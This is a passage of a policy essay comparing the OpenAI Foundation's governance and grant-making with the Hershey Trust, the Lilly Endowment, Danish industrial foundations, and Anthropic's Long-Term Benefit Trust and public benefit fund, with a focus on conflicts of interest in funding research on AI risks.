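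Neither California nor Delaware limits how many directors can sit on both of OpenAI's boards. Under Pennsylvania's limit of three for Hershey, six of OpenAI's nine dual directors would have to give up one of their seats. An advance notice rule would also have let Bonta ask, before Vélez and Vince joined, why they needed seats on both boards.

The Hershey case gives mixed support to people who would keep OpenAI's structure and rely on attorneys general. The state removed half the board, but it needed two attempts. It was also pursuing high pay, favours and overlapping jobs, which are much easier to document than a reluctance to fund certain research. The trustees had little freedom over grants, because Hershey had decided that the money was for the school.

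A state's interests can also differ from a charity's. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the chocolate company so its wealth wouldn't depend on a single business. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, partly to protect jobs in the town of Hershey. The trust's votes have kept the company independent since then. Food Dive reported that Hershey turned down a $23 billion offer from the food company Mondelez shortly before the 2016 settlement. If the OpenAI Foundation wanted to sell most of its stake to pay for grants, California might worry about jobs and tax revenue too.

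### The Lilly Endowment's stake without control

The Lilly Endowment held about 92 million Eli Lilly shares at the end of 2025, or 9.8% of the company, according to PortfolioSavvy's summary of its filing. That is well under the limit on how much of a business a private foundation can own.

Lilly Endowment's board still has links with Eli Lilly. The endowment's *Annual Report* (2026) lists eleven active directors, including John Lechleiter, who ran the company until the end of 2016, and Charles Golden, its former finance chief. Neither seems to sit on the company's board now. They probably think well of their old employer, but they don't have a legal duty to its shareholders when they vote on a grant.

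The Lilly Endowment has to spend more when its Eli Lilly shares rise. Weight-loss and diabetes drugs pushed up the company's share price, and the Endowment's assets grew by about 29% in 2024, to $79.9 billion. It therefore had to give away nearly $3.6 billion in 2025, compared with the $2.3 billion it gave away in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation has about twice the assets and a spending target of at least $1 billion.

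Taylor's argument that the charity benefits as the company grows therefore works much better for Eli Lilly. After a good year, the Endowment's directors can't leave all the gains in the shares, whereas OpenAI's can. The payout rule works smoothly partly because Eli Lilly's shares trade on the stock market, so the Endowment can always sell some to raise cash.

The Endowment is also much more open than the OpenAI Foundation. Lilly Endowment's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) has about 30 pages of grant approvals, along with audited accounts and an explanation of how to apply.

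Critics who want OpenAI's shares to go to an independent charity can point to the Endowment as a model. It has relied on one company's shares for its funding for decades without running the company. But its grants are mostly for community development, religion and education in Indiana and beyond, and few of them could affect the sales of a drug. The public also relies on a government regulator, rather than the Endowment, to keep dangerous drugs off the market. OpenAI's models face no equivalent approval process, so the public would lose more if OpenAI's nonprofit gave up control of the company.

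### Research on industrial foundations

Scholars call a foundation that owns a business an industrial or enterprise foundation. Such foundations own Bosch, Carlsberg, Ikea, Rolex and other companies, according to *Enterprise Foundations* (Thomsen and Kavadis, 2022). Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, has done much of the research on them.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used accounting data from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than those owned by families or many small shareholders. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because no owner gets rich by making them efficient and the foundation usually has most of its money in one business. Thomsen's later review of studies from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the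 United States, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, concluded that foundation ownership is financially sustainable.

These results suggest that control by a charity won't ruin OpenAI as a business, but they don't prove that foundation ownership improves a company. Founders tend to give a foundation a business that is already doing well, and a foundation whose company fails may disappear from the data. Much of the evidence also comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains that such foundations are common enough there for statistical work. Findings about companies such as a Danish brewer in the 1980s are weak evidence about a company that raises $122 billion at a time.

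*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, is more relevant to the shared board. It compared a little over 100 Danish companies owned by foundations and found that companies did better when there was more distance between the people running the foundation and the people running the company. The distance may not have caused the better results, because better-run foundations may have chosen to keep it. Still, the finding goes against the idea that a company needs to share directors with its foundation to do well.

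None of these studies seems to have measured whether a foundation's ties to its company affect its grants. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues noted that earlier work had mainly looked at financial performance. To test the critics' claim about OpenAI, a researcher would need to compare the grants of foundations that share a board with their company with the grants of foundations that have a separate board. The comparison would also have to include rejected proposals, which foundations rarely publish.

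The research has a conflict of interest. Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the project behind *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* (Kuhn and Thomsen, 2018). The Novo Nordisk Foundation also endowed Thomsen's professorship, according to Copenhagen Business School. Lüders and Thomsen (2024) argued that enterprise foundations can help create a better future, and Lüders was a senior executive at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. These ties don't make the accounting data wrong, but researchers without such funding should check the results.

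### Anthropic's trust chooses directors, not grants

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects company directors but has no grant budget. The trust holds a special class of shares with no claim on profits, and Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company. A trustee who wants to delay a risky model therefore doesn't have to worry about reducing a charity's wealth.

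Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The trust has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The other members are the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank. The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

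Cuéllar's move shows a risk that an independent body for OpenAI should be designed to avoid. A trustee who might want a job at the company they oversee has a reason to stay friendly with it, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic. OpenAI could bar members of an independent grants committee from working for the company for a few years after they leave the committee.

A vacancy has also weakened the trust's majority. Jay Kreps resigned in May from one of the trust's four board seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The seat was still empty in late October, so the trust had chosen only three of the six serving directors. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force before the listing.

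The company also has some say over the trust's choices. A board committee can refuse to approve the trust's candidate for one of the four seats and let employees vote on it instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to Reuters in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust can also block some major decisions, but its governing terms were still undisclosed in late October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

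### Anthropic's money for public benefit

The trust does not decide how the founders and employees give away their money. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge. Together with a new company fund, these pledges cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026).

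The fund accounts for 5 percentage points of that, which leaves about 15% of the shares for individuals to give away. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, those shares would be worth about $225 billion, more than the OpenAI Foundation's entire holdings.

Each of these donors can decide privately. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, a person who gives directly to a laboratory doesn't have to name it in a public tax return. An attorney general also can't force a founder to keep a promise to give unless it is a binding pledge to a particular charity.

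Private giving has one advantage for AI safety groups. A group that annoys one Anthropic employee can ask another for money, whereas a group rejected by the OpenAI Foundation's board gets nothing from the foundation. But these donors may own Anthropic shares for years, so they too could lose money if a grantee finds a serious fault in Claude. They may also share views about AI from working at the same company.

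Donors who give shares to a charity sometimes keep the votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares that two charities hold. A charity in that position can spend the money from its shares but can't vote them against the company's leaders.

The new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is closer to the OpenAI Foundation. If stockholders approved, it would start with 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a set baseline. The fund could give money to nonprofits or directly to people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI.

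Anthropic chose to make the fund a company it owns outright, not a charity, so the fund doesn't have to meet a payout rule or file a public return listing its grants. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's arrangement provides better oversight, because two attorneys general can hold the Foundation's directors to its mission.

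### Grants about risks the company helps create

The OpenAI Foundation can copy Hershey's limit on shared directors, Novo Nordisk's use of expert committees and Lilly's practice of listing its grants each year. Its hardest problem, which none of the three has had to solve, is how to fund work on dangers that its own company may be causing.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest parallel, since it funds medical research. It would face a similar choice if a university asked it for $50 million to look for unknown harms from Ozempic. But drug regulators already require Novo Nordisk to test its products and report side effects, so patients would have some protection even if the Foundation refused. Outside testing of AI models depends much more on AI companies choosing to give access and on a small number of funders.

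In 2017 the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation for research on ending smoking. Although the foundation had its own board and said it was independent, the World Health Organization urged governments and health bodies not to work with it, and a group of public health schools said they would refuse its money.

OpenAI's position is better than that, because AI has large benefits that cigarettes don't and the Foundation controls the company instead of depending on its donations. Even so, a separate board might not be enough to convince an AI safety laboratory that it can take the money and keep its reputation. The laboratory would also need the same freedom to publish as SecureBio, and several years of funding that the Foundation could not withdraw because of an unwelcome result.
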